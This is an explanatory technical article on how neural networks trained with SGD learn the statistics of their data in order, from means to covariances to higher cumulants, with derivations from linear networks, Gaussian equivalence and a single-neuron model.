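# How neural networks learn the statistics of their data in order, from means to higher-order correlations

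## What it means for a network to learn a statistic of its data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training tunes the weights on examples until most of the network's outputs are right. The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of those outputs to depend first on simple statistics of the data, starting with averages and then correlations between pairs of variables, and only later on statistics that involve three or more variables at once. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) named the bias and proposed it as a conjecture about classifiers. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) cites eight studies that support it, four on classifying images and four on predicting the next word or word fragment in a text.

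### Moments and cumulants

Suppose each example is a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072, since each pixel has three colour values. The examples are drawn from a probability distribution called the data distribution. In a classification task, each example also has a label, such as "cat" or "ship", and each class has its own distribution. A classifier can only use differences between these class distributions.

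A moment is the average of a product of input variables, and its order is the number of variables in the product, counting repeats. If $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the data distribution, then $\mathbb{E}[x_1]$ is a moment of order one, and $\mathbb{E}[x_1 x_2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]$ are moments of order two.

High-order moments have a drawback, which is that they repeat information from lower orders. If two pixels are both bright on average, the average of their product is large even when the two vary independently. Subtracting the product of the means removes this effect and leaves the covariance,

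$$C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j] - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j],$$

which is positive when the two variables tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance, $\sigma^2$.

Cumulants extend this subtraction to every order. A cumulant is a moment minus everything that the lower orders already predict. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance, and the third is the average product of three variables' deviations from their means. From the fourth order on, the pairwise part needs subtracting too. For variables with mean zero,

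$$\kappa_{ijkl} = \mathbb{E}[x_i x_j x_k x_l] - C_{ij}C_{kl} - C_{ik}C_{jl} - C_{il}C_{jk}.$$

The formula has three products because four variables can be split into two pairs in three ways. When all four are the same variable $x$, it becomes $\kappa_4 = \mathbb{E}[x^4] - 3\sigma^4$. "Higher-order statistics" means cumulants of order three and above.

A higher-order statistic can capture a dependence that the means and covariances miss. For example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the results of two fair coin tosses, each recorded as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $x_3 = x_1 x_2$. Every mean is zero and every pair of variables is independent, so the means and covariances are the same as for three independent coins. But any two of the variables determine the third. This dependence appears in the third cumulant of the triple, which is 1 because the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ always equals 1.

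The number of such quantities grows quickly with the order. A distribution over 32-by-32 colour photographs has about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances and about 4.8 billion distinct third-order cumulants.

For a single variable, one function contains the whole list. The cumulant generating function is

$$K(t) = \log \mathbb{E}[e^{tx}] = \kappa_1 t + \frac{\kappa_2 t^2}{2} + \frac{\kappa_3 t^3}{6} + \frac{\kappa_4 t^4}{24} + \cdots$$

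and the cumulants are the coefficients of its series, up to the factorials. (Some distributions have tails too heavy for this average to exist. Replacing $t$ by an imaginary number avoids the problem, and much of the theory works with that version.) Because of the logarithm, the cumulants of a sum of independent variables are the sums of their cumulants, which is not true of moments.

### Two variables with the same mean and variance

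The Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, has the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The standard Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Compare it with a fair coin that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$. The coin also has mean 0, and since its square is always 1, it also has variance 1. Both distributions are symmetric about zero, so both third cumulants vanish. The fourth moments differ. For the coin $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 1$ and for the Gaussian $\mathbb{E}[x^4] = 3$, which gives fourth cumulants of $1 - 3 = -2$ and $3 - 3 = 0$.

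Now let these be the two equally common classes of a classification task, with a single number $x$ as the input. Both classes have the same mean and variance, so a classifier that depends only on those statistics can do no better than guess, and is wrong half the time. A rule that labels $x$ "coin" whenever its absolute value is between 0.5 and 1.5 classifies every coin example and about half of the Gaussian examples correctly, for an overall error of roughly 24%. A rule that labels $x$ "coin" only when it is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ makes no errors, since a Gaussian variable has probability zero of taking either value.

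A variable that matches a Gaussian through the fourth order need not be Gaussian either. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a counterexample, a variable that takes the values $-a$, 0 and $a$ with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Its fourth cumulant is zero for every $a$. With $a = \sqrt{3}$ it also has variance 1, and its moments first differ from those of the standard Gaussian at order six.

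| Variable | Mean | Variance | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | Sixth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin, $\pm 1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 16 |
| Three values, $a = \sqrt{3}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

### Why the list of cumulants stops at two or never

The cumulant generating function of a Gaussian variable is $K(t) = \mu t + \sigma^2 t^2/2$, so all its cumulants beyond the second are zero. Conversely, a variable whose cumulants are all zero from the third order on must be Gaussian. Forré proves this using moments. The cumulants determine every moment, so such a variable has the same moments as a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Moments do not always determine a distribution, but Gaussian moments grow slowly enough that only one distribution has them. With several variables, the same argument applies to each weighted sum of them,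 and the distributions of all the weighted sums together determine the joint distribution. Means and covariances therefore specify a Gaussian completely in any number of dimensions.

No distribution can have a chosen mean, variance and non-zero third cumulant while all its higher cumulants are zero. A theorem that Marcinkiewicz published in 1939 implies that a distribution has either no non-zero cumulants above the second order or infinitely many.

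The third-order case is short enough to work through. Take mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that $K(t) = t^2/2 + \kappa_3 t^3/6$ with $\kappa_3 > 0$. For real numbers $a$ and $b$, the complex number $e^{ibx}$ always has size 1. Multiplying $e^{ax}$ by it can cause cancellation in an average but can never make the average larger, so the size of $\mathbb{E}[e^{(a+ib)x}]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[e^{ax}]$. Inserting $t = a + ib$ into the supposed formula for $K$ gives

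$$\frac{\left|\mathbb{E}[e^{(a+ib)x}]\right|}{\mathbb{E}[e^{ax}]} = \exp\left(-\frac{b^2}{2}\,(1 + \kappa_3 a)\right).$$

Once $a$ is below $-1/\kappa_3$, the exponent is positive for any non-zero $b$ and the ratio exceeds 1, which is impossible. A negative $\kappa_3$ leads to the same contradiction with the sign of $a$ reversed, and a series that ends at any higher order violates the same inequality for some $a$ and $b$. The coin's series does not end. Its generating function is $\log\cosh t$, and its cumulants of even order are 1, −2, 16, −272 and so on.

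This theorem limits every experiment on the order in which networks learn. The ideal test would use a series of artificial datasets. The first would match only the means of the real data, the second would also match the covariances, and the third would also match the third cumulants, with all higher cumulants equal to zero in each case. Gaussian distributions can provide the first two datasets, but the theorem rules out the third. Beyond that point, Refinetti and colleagues used images from generative neural networks, which resemble the real ones more and more closely without a sharp cut-off at any order.

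The theorem implies that a distribution with any non-zero cumulant beyond the second has infinitely many. An artificial dataset can still match the first three cumulants of a real one, but the experimenter has to accept whatever values the construction produces at higher orders. An experiment can therefore cleanly separate pairwise statistics from all higher-order ones, but separating the third order from the fourth is much harder.

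### Training and test error

Training begins from random weights. A loss function assigns each example a penalty that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes an example $(x_t, y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the label, and shifts all the weights $w$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss on it fastest:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w\, \ell(w_t; x_t, y_t).$$

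The gradient $\nabla_w \ell$ lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Practitioners usually average the gradient over a small batch of examples. The procedure never computes a covariance or any other cumulant, so if the network learns the statistics of its data in some order, it does so through the accumulated effect of many weight updates.

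In online learning, every step uses a new example that is never reused. The number of steps therefore equals the number of examples, or a fixed fraction of it when training in batches, so how long a network takes to learn something also tells us how many examples it needs. The solvable models in this field mostly assume online learning. Ordinary training instead passes many times over a fixed set of examples. Refinetti and colleagues, for example, made 200 passes in their image experiments, in batches of 128 images.

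A network that sees the same examples repeatedly can lower its loss by memorising them, so the training loss is a poor guide to what it has learned about the distribution. Researchers therefore also record the test error throughout training. This is the share of new examples from the data distribution that the network gets wrong, and test accuracy is one minus the test error. A network generalises to the extent that its test error is low. Most of the evidence for the distributional simplicity bias comes from comparing curves of test error over training.

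### Present, useful, and used

A network uses only means and covariances at a given step if replacing the data with other data that have the same means and covariances, but different higher cumulants, would leave its performance at that step unchanged. Calling a statistic "learned" in this sense is a weaker claim than saying that the network stores it somewhere, and it is easier to test.

A network using a statistic is different from the statistic being present in the data or useful for the task. A statistic is present if the data distribution has it, whatever the task. It is useful if the classes differ in it in a way that improves the best possible classifier. Suppose that cat pictures and ship pictures both contain one pixel that behaves like the coin above, independently of the rest of the image. Its fourth cumulant of −2 is present in both classes but doesn't help to distinguish them.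 In the task of telling a coin from a Gaussian, the same fourth cumulant is useful from the outset, but a network with fresh random weights does not yet use it. Refinetti and colleagues state that a single neuron goes beyond the Gaussian description of its data only if the higher cumulants are relevant to the task. A network may also use a cumulant partially, depending on it only along a few directions in the input space where it is large.

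A researcher can in principle establish whether a statistic is present and useful from the data alone, without training a network. Finding out whether a network uses it requires an intervention. One kind alters the training data and keeps the test data real. Another trains on the full data and alters the test set. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, used the second kind on a synthetic task with two classes. One class is featureless Gaussian noise. The other differs from it in its mean, in its variance along a second direction, and in a $\pm 1$ variable along a third, which they rescaled so that it cannot be detected from the covariance. They measured one network's error throughout training on the full test set and on "censored" sets that lack some of these signals. At first the error on the full set equalled the error on a set where only the means differ, so the network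 was using only the means, although all three signals were present and useful throughout. The curves separated later, as the network picked up the covariance and finally the higher cumulants.

Evidence is weaker without an intervention, because a network whose outputs match pairwise statistics early in training might be following something else that coincides with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues more generally that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence of how data statistics shape a model, but that researchers seldom make them at realistic scale because of the cost.

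*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often in the training data, and that low-order statistics happen to explain those patterns because of nature or the way people collect data. The synthetic task of Bardone and Goldt counts against this as a full explanation. Every example of the second class carries the mean, covariance and higher-order signals, so all three are equally frequent. The network still learned the higher-order signal last, although it had the largest nominal strength (10, against 5 for the covariance and 1 for the mean). The evidence from photographs and text is less clear-cut, because their frequent patterns and low-order patterns may largely be the same.

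## Before 2022: simple functions first, and Gaussian models of data

Before 2022, most research on the order in which networks learn described the functions they compute, for example by showing that they learn linear functions before non-linear ones. A largely separate line of work, rooted in statistical physics, modelled the data, often as Gaussian. The idea of a distributional simplicity bias came from an experiment in which such a Gaussian model stopped working partway through training.

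### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

Even a network with two layers of weights and no non-linearity learns in stages. Its output is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, where $x$ is the input and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices of the first and second layers. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes the course of training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out that course exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

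Let the target $y$ be a list of numbers and write $W = W_2 W_1$. Expanding the average squared error gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|y - Wx\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|y\|^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(W\,\mathbb{E}[x y^T]\right) + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(W\,\mathbb{E}[x x^T]\,W^T\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The data enter only through averages of products of two variables. With a small learning rate, a linear network trained on squared error therefore never uses higher-order statistics, however long it trains. All its stages are stages within the second order.

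Saxe and colleagues simplified further by assuming uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, which leaves only the input-output correlation matrix $\mathbb{E}[y x^T]$. (If $y$ has one entry per class, equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, each row of this matrix is the mean input of one class times the frequency of that class.) Any matrix splits into a sum of modes, its singular value decomposition:

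$$\mathbb{E}[y x^T] = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^T.$$

Each mode links one pattern of inputs, $v_\alpha$, to one pattern of outputs, $u_\alpha$, and the strength $s_\alpha$ measures how closely the two go together. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) gives the example of a network that predicts the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One strong mode separates the animals from the plants, and weaker modes separate the bird from the fish and the tree from the flower.

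Now follow a single mode of strength $s$, and suppose that the initial weights keep the modes from interfering with each other. Let $p$ be the weight from the mode's input pattern to the hidden layer and $q$ the weight from there to its output pattern. The network then reproduces the mode with strength $a = pq$. Gradient descent on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - pq)^2$ changes the two weights according to

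$$\tau \frac{dp}{dt} = q\,(s - pq), \qquad \tau \frac{dq}{dt} = p\,(s - pq),$$

with a time constant $\tau$ that is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If $p$ and $q$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{(p^2 + q^2)(s - a)}{\tau} = \frac{2a(s - a)}{\tau}.$$

Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to $a$ itself, and slow again at the end because $s - a$ shrinks. Separating the variables and integrating from an initial value $a_0$ gives

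$$\frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{a\,(s - a_0)}{a_0\,(s - a)} = \frac{2t}{\tau}, \qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}.$$

Setting $a = s/2$ in the first formula shows when the mode reaches half its final size:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s - a_0}{a_0}.$$

A mode of strength 4 that starts from $a_0 = 0.01$ reaches half its final size at about $0.75\,\tau$, and a mode of strength 1 does so at about $2.3\,\tau$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached only 4% of its final size. Starting from $a_0 = 10^{-6}$ delays the half-way points to $1.9\,\tau$ and $6.9\,\tau$. A mode of strength $s$ still takes $2.2\,\tau/s$ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final size, whatever the starting value, so small initial weights lead to long waits followed by comparatively sudden rises.

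A network with a single weight matrix, by contrast, learns every mode at the same rate if the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The strength $b$ of each mode follows $db/dt = (s - b)/\tau$, and from a start near zero every mode reaches half its final size at about $0.69\,\tau$. If the input pattern has variance $v$ instead, the equation becomes $db/dt = (s - vb)/\tau$, and the mode approaches its final value at the rate $v/\tau$. Even one layer then learns high-variance directions first. In photographs, the variances along different directions are very unequal because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

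Learning mode by mode also produces temporary mistakes. In the canary-and-salmon example, the predicted value of "can fly" for the salmon first rises, because the early modes group the salmon with the canary. It falls later, when the network learns the weaker mode that distinguishes birds from fish.

The exact solution requires specially aligned initial weights, but Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that small random weights produce similar curves, with some delay while the modes compete. They also trained a non-linear network on 32 items with 1,000 features each. Its modes rose similarly, although they warned that the agreement probably depends on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, adds that deep linear networks are good models of some recent methods that train without labels.

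### A plateau before the hidden units specialise

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved a non-linear case using two networks of the same type. A fixed "teacher" supplies the correct output for each random input, and a "student" learns to imitate it through online learning. In both networks, a hidden unit with weights $w_i$ computes $g(w_i \cdot x)$, where $g$ is an S-shaped function and $w_i \cdot x$ is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. Each network outputs the sum of its hidden units' values.

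The student may have thousands of weights, but its average error depends only on the overlaps (dot products) among the student's weight vectors and between them and the teacher's. Saad and Solla derived differential equations for these overlaps that are exact when the input dimension is very large. In the solution for three hidden units in each network, the error first drops quickly and then plateaus at a predicted 0.0203 for small learning rates. By their formula, a student whose output is always zero has an error of 0.5, so about 96% of that error is gone before the plateau.

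On the plateau, every student unit overlaps equally with all three teacher units. The student units are therefore redundant, and the student's output depends almost entirely on one direction in input space, the sum of the teacher's three weight vectors. If a student unit overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit than with the others, the difference grows until each student unit matches a different teacher unit, and the error then falls towards zero. The plateau lasts longer when the initial overlaps are closer to symmetric, and for small learning rates its length is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Later theory describes such plateaus as the passage from one saddle point of the loss to the next.

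The inputs in this model are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, and their higher cumulants do not appear in the equations. The plateau therefore comes from the teacher's function and the symmetry among the student's units. A plateau in a learning curve does not by itself show that a network has started learning a higher order of statistics.

### An almost linear classifier comes first

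In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), often cited under co-author Kalimeris's name, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues examined whether larger networks trained on real images also begin by learning something simple. They measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of the inputs and picks the class according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

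Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two classifiers can both be right 75% of the time on quite different examples. Nakkiran and colleagues used mutual information instead. If $F$ is the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ the true label, then $I(F;Y)$ is the amount by which knowing $F$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The conditional version, $I(F;Y\,|\,L)$, is the reduction that $F$ still provides to someone who already knows $L$. The difference,

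$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\,|\,L),$$

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. If the network's prediction adds nothing to the linear one, $\mu$ equals $I(F;Y)$.

They trained networks on four tasks with two classes each. One task used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and two used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The networks for these three image tasks were convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The fourth task had Gaussian inputs with 100 variables and labels that depended on a linear term plus a sine wave. They computed the ratio $\mu / I(F;Y)$ at the step where each network first matched the linear classifier's mutual information with the label. For comparison, they replaced the linear classifier with an artificial one that was equally informative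 about the label but made its errors at random.

| Task | Accuracy of a linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random-error classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

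(The paper's main text assigns the pair 0.80 and 0.31 to the other CIFAR-10 task.) In each case the linear classifier explains much more than the control, so the early network resembles a linear classifier specifically. But it leaves between a fifth and a quarter of the performance unexplained at this point, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it accounts for almost all of it. For the task with the first and last five classes, many linear classifiers do about equally well, and the experimenters picked one by fitting it to the network's own outputs, so some of the agreement there may come from that choice.

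As training continued, $\mu$ levelled off instead of falling, even after the network fitted every training example. The network kept what it shared with the linear classifier and added to it. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern beyond the linear stage when they compared an 18-layer network with networks of two, four and six layers. The smaller networks explained 0.68, 0.72 and 0.72 of the 18-layer network's performance at the corresponding steps, compared with 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40 for the controls.

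These measurements concern agreement on examples from the data distribution. In one of their illustrations, the data lay close to a single line. After a few hundred steps, the network's boundary between the classes was strongly curved in regions away from the data, but a linear rule could still reproduce most of the network's predictions on the data. Refinetti and colleagues mention related evidence from Mangalam and Prabhu, who reported in 2019 that deep networks first learn the examples that shallow models can also classify.

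Networks also tend to fit low frequencies before high ones, a preference called spectral bias. "Frequency" here means how rapidly the target changes as the input changes, not how fine the detail is within an image. If the target is $\sin(x) + \sin(20x)$, for example, a network tends to fit the slow wave, $\sin(x)$, first. Refinetti and colleagues cite six papers from 2018 to 2022 as evidence for this bias. The cause is clearest in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features and, like the single-layer network above, learns some directions faster than others. The fast directions usually correspond to smooth functions.

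### Gaussian equivalence

Saad and Solla's method works because a hidden unit depends on the input only through one number, the weighted sum $\lambda = w \cdot x$, called its pre-activation. The average error of a network with three hidden units on inputs with a thousand variables therefore depends only on the joint distribution of a few pre-activations. If this distribution is Gaussian, its means and covariances determine the error.

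Pre-activations can be nearly Gaussian even when the inputs are not. Suppose that the inputs are $d$ independent fair coins with values $\pm 1$, and scale the weights so that $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$. The weight $w_i$ multiplies a coin's fourth cumulant of −2 by $w_i^4$, and the cumulants of independent variables add up, so

$$\kappa_4(\lambda) = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i^4.$$

If all the weights are equal, the fourth cumulant is $-2/d$, or −0.005 for 400 inputs, which is close to the Gaussian value of zero. If one weight is 1 and the rest are zero, the pre-activation is a single coin flip and its fourth cumulant is −2. Whether the pre-activations are Gaussian therefore depends on how the weights are spread as well as on the data.

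Gaussian equivalence is the claim that a network's error on non-Gaussian data equals its error on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance (class by class, in a classification task). Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020). Their data have the form $x = \sigma(Ac)$, where $c$ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, $A$ is a matrix and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function applied to each entry. These inputs are not Gaussian, but the theorem bounds how far the network's pre-activations can be from Gaussian. The bound is useful only if $\sigma$ is smooth enough, no single weight of the network is too large, and the correlations between inputs are weak in a sense that involves both $A$ and the network's weights.

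Goldt and colleagues offered a conjecture for data from generators with many layers. It covers networks with a few hidden units trained by online SGD, and models that fit one layer of weights on top of fixed features, when the number of training examples is proportional to the input dimension. They tested it on generative networks pretrained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the predicted errors matched the simulations. The inputs were fairly realistic images, but a random teacher network produced the labels from the hidden numbers $c$, so the experiments did not test whether the theory holds for distinctions such as cat and dog.

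Since the late 1980s, physicists had analysed learning by reducing a large network to equations for a few overlaps, but they had to assume that the components of each input were drawn independently at random. Gaussian equivalence was useful because it let them keep these equations for inputs with a realistic covariance. Several groups proved or used versions of it for models with one or two layers. But if it held throughout training on real images, the higher cumulants of those images would not affect the error of the networks it covers.

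### The experiment in which the Gaussian theory failed

Edges are one reason to doubt that. A Gaussian image with the same covariance as a photograph looks blurry, because sharp edges require particular relations among many pixels at once. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) built a classification task in which they could control the sharpness of edges.

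They began with a Gaussian image $z$ in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. Each pixel then passes through a saturating function:

$$x_i = \frac{\psi(g z_i)}{Z(g)},$$

where $\psi$ is S-shaped, $g$ is a gain and $Z(g)$ keeps the variance at 1. With a small gain, $\psi$ is almost linear and the image stays nearly Gaussian. With a large gain, most pixels end up close to one of two values, and the image consists of light and dark patches with sharp borders. In the limit each pixel behaves like the fair coin, although neighbouring coins are correlated. The two classes differ in their correlation length, which is the typical size of a patch. Both have mean zero, and by symmetry their third cumulants vanish, so the classes differ first in their covariances and then in their fourth cumulants.

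As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew Gaussian images with the same covariance as each class after the saturating step, so any difference in the outcome had to come from the higher cumulants.

They trained a network with 100 hidden units on images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network was fully connected, so every hidden unit received every pixel, and it reached an accuracy above 98%. About half the hidden units developed localised filters, with large weights in one small region of the image and weights near zero elsewhere. The other half developed wave-like patterns that spread across the whole image. On the Gaussian control, accuracy was only slightly lower, but all the hidden units developed wave-like patterns. In further runs, the localised filters together covered the image and resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task, even though the fully connected design does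 not favour nearby pixels.

To follow the filters over time, they computed the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is $1/d$ for evenly spread weights and 1 when a single weight carries everything. For weights scaled to $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$, it is the same sum of fourth powers that controls the fourth cumulant of the pre-activation in the coin example. A network with localised filters should therefore violate Gaussian equivalence.

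Gaussian equivalence failed partway through training. Ingrosso and Goldt trained networks with eight hidden units on one-dimensional images of 400 pixels. Early on, a network trained on the sharp-edged images had the same test error as one trained on the Gaussian control, whether the second network was tested on the control or on the sharp-edged images. This error also matched the one that Gaussian equivalence predicts. After roughly 100 steps per input dimension, or about 40,000 examples, the measured error diverged from the prediction. At the same point, the IPR began to rise and the fourth cumulant of the pre-activations, until then close to zero, turned negative.

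A simplified model with one neuron and a cubic activation function shows what drives the change. Averaged over the data, its weights follow an equation of the form

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \sum_j A_{ij} w_j + c \sum_{j,k,l} \bar{\kappa}_{ijkl}\, w_j w_k w_l,$$

where $A$ depends on the covariances of the two classes and on the current size of the pre-activations, $\bar{\kappa}$ is the average of their fourth cumulants and $c$ is a coefficient. Ingrosso and Goldt solved it with and without the second sum. With that sum, the filter became more localised as they raised the gain. Without it, the filter stayed spread out at every gain. The equation also suggests why the covariances act first. If the pixels were independent coins and every weight equalled $1/\sqrt{d}$, the first sum would be of order $d^{-1/2}$ and the second only of order $d^{-3/2}$. The fourth cumulant gains influence once the weights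 begin to concentrate on a few pixels.

The control makes the evidence strong for this task, and Ingrosso and Goldt also found localised filters when they changed the activation function, changed the loss or trained both layers. It is less certain that the result extends to photographs. They point out that fully connected networks trained to classify real images had not developed convolutional filters without special measures such as pruning weights. Such networks may therefore learn something other than localised filters from the higher cumulants of photographs.

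The earlier work on simple functions could not answer the question either, because a function's complexity is not the same as the order of the statistics it depends on. Separating two classes with equal means and unequal variances requires a non-linear classifier, but second-order statistics are enough to build it. Conversely, a single neuron can only separate two classes with a flat boundary, but Refinetti and colleagues found that Gaussian equivalence fails for a single neuron too. Ingrosso and Goldt left the move from pairwise to higher-order statistics for future work. It was still unclear which features of real data a deep network uses and when in training it starts to use them.

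## A single neuron that learns means, then covariances, then the rest, 2022

Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that a parametric model trained on a classification task using SGD "discriminates its inputs using increasingly ...". A parametric model is any function with adjustable constants, so the conjecture covers both single neurons and deep networks. The evidence for deep networks is experimental, but for one neuron trained on an artificial dataset, the equations of training show where each order of statistics enters.

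### Two rectangles and one neuron

Each input in this dataset is a list of $D$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The pair $(x_1, x_2)$ is drawn uniformly from a different rectangle for each class. The other $D - 2$ numbers are independent standard Gaussians for both classes. The rectangles have the same shape and lie symmetrically about the origin, so the class means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and both classes have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A line parallel to the $x_1$ axis separates the rectangles without error. Refinetti and colleagues call this classifier the "oracle".

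The network is a perceptron, which consists of a single neuron with output

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\lambda), \qquad \lambda = \frac{w \cdot x}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped activation function. The examples below use $\sigma = \tanh$, which rises from $-1$ to $1$ and is zero at $\lambda = 0$. The sign of the output is the predicted class, so the boundary between the classes is the straight line (in $D$ dimensions, the flat surface) through the origin at right angles to $w$. As Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, note, the model has no adjustable threshold. It doesn't need one here because the classes are symmetric about the origin.

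Refinetti and colleagues trained the perceptron by online learning on the square loss $(\sigma(\lambda) - y)^2$, from random Gaussian weights of variance 1. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the many steps of SGD add up to a smooth motion against the average gradient, called gradient flow:

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\left[(y - \sigma(\lambda))\,\sigma'(\lambda)\,x\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\eta}.$$

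Here $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation function, and $\tau$ absorbs the constant factors of the gradient. (The paper's equation omits the minus sign of gradient descent, so it has $\sigma(\lambda) - y$ in place of $y - \sigma(\lambda)$. The conference poster by Refinetti and colleagues includes the minus sign.) From here on, $w$ absorbs the factor $1/\sqrt{D}$, so $\lambda = w \cdot x$.

### How the gradient splits into moments

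The next step is to expand the activation function around $\lambda = 0$. Write

$$\sigma(\lambda) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \beta_k \lambda^k, \qquad \sigma(\lambda)\,\sigma'(\lambda) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_k \lambda^k.$$

The gradient flow becomes

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = \sum_{k \ge 0} \left( (k+1)\,\beta_{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}[y \lambda^k x] - \gamma_k\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^k x] \right).$$

Since $\lambda$ is a weighted sum of inputs, $\lambda^k x$ is a sum of products of $k+1$ inputs. Order $k$ of the expansion therefore contains moments of order $k+1$, multiplied by products of $k$ weights. The averages that contain $y$ measure how the two classes differ, while the rest depend only on the pooled data, meaning both classes together without labels.

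For $\tanh$, the even coefficients $\beta_0, \beta_2, \dots$ are zero, and the expansion begins

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[yx] - \mathbb{E}[\lambda x] - \mathbb{E}[y\lambda^2 x] + \frac{4}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda^3 x] + \cdots$$

Refinetti and colleagues cut this series off after one term, then two, and so on, and asked which direction the weights approach in each case. Only the direction matters for classification, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't move the boundary.

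### From the difference of means to Fisher's discriminant

At order zero, the flow is

$$\tau \frac{dw}{dt} = \mathbb{E}[yx] = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{2} = \mu,$$

where $\mu_+ = \mu$ and $\mu_- = -\mu$ are the class means. The weights grow without limit in the direction of the difference of means. The random starting weights on the $D-2$ uninformative inputs stay as they are, but they matter less and less as the informative weights outgrow them. Refinetti and colleagues call the resulting rule the naïve classifier. It assigns an input to the class with the nearer mean.

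Order one adds the term $-\mathbb{E}[\lambda x] = -\mathbb{E}[xx^T]\,w$. This contains the second moment of the pooled data, and it isn't obvious how a statistic that ignores the labels can help to tell the classes apart. The answer is that the pooled second moment has two parts, the spread within each class and the distance between the class means:

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^T] = \Sigma + \mu\mu^T.$$

The flow stops when $(\Sigma + \mu\mu^T)\,w = \mu$. Moving the second part to the right-hand side gives $\Sigma w = (1 - \mu \cdot w)\,\mu$, and since $1 - \mu \cdot w$ is just a number,

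$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance. Among all weighted sums of the inputs, it maximises the squared distance between the class means relative to the variance within each class. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, no other classifier makes fewer errors.

(If the class covariances differed, order one would contain a further term, $2\beta_2\,\mathbb{E}[y\lambda x]$. In the rectangular dataset they are equal, and for $\tanh$ the coefficient is zero anyway.)

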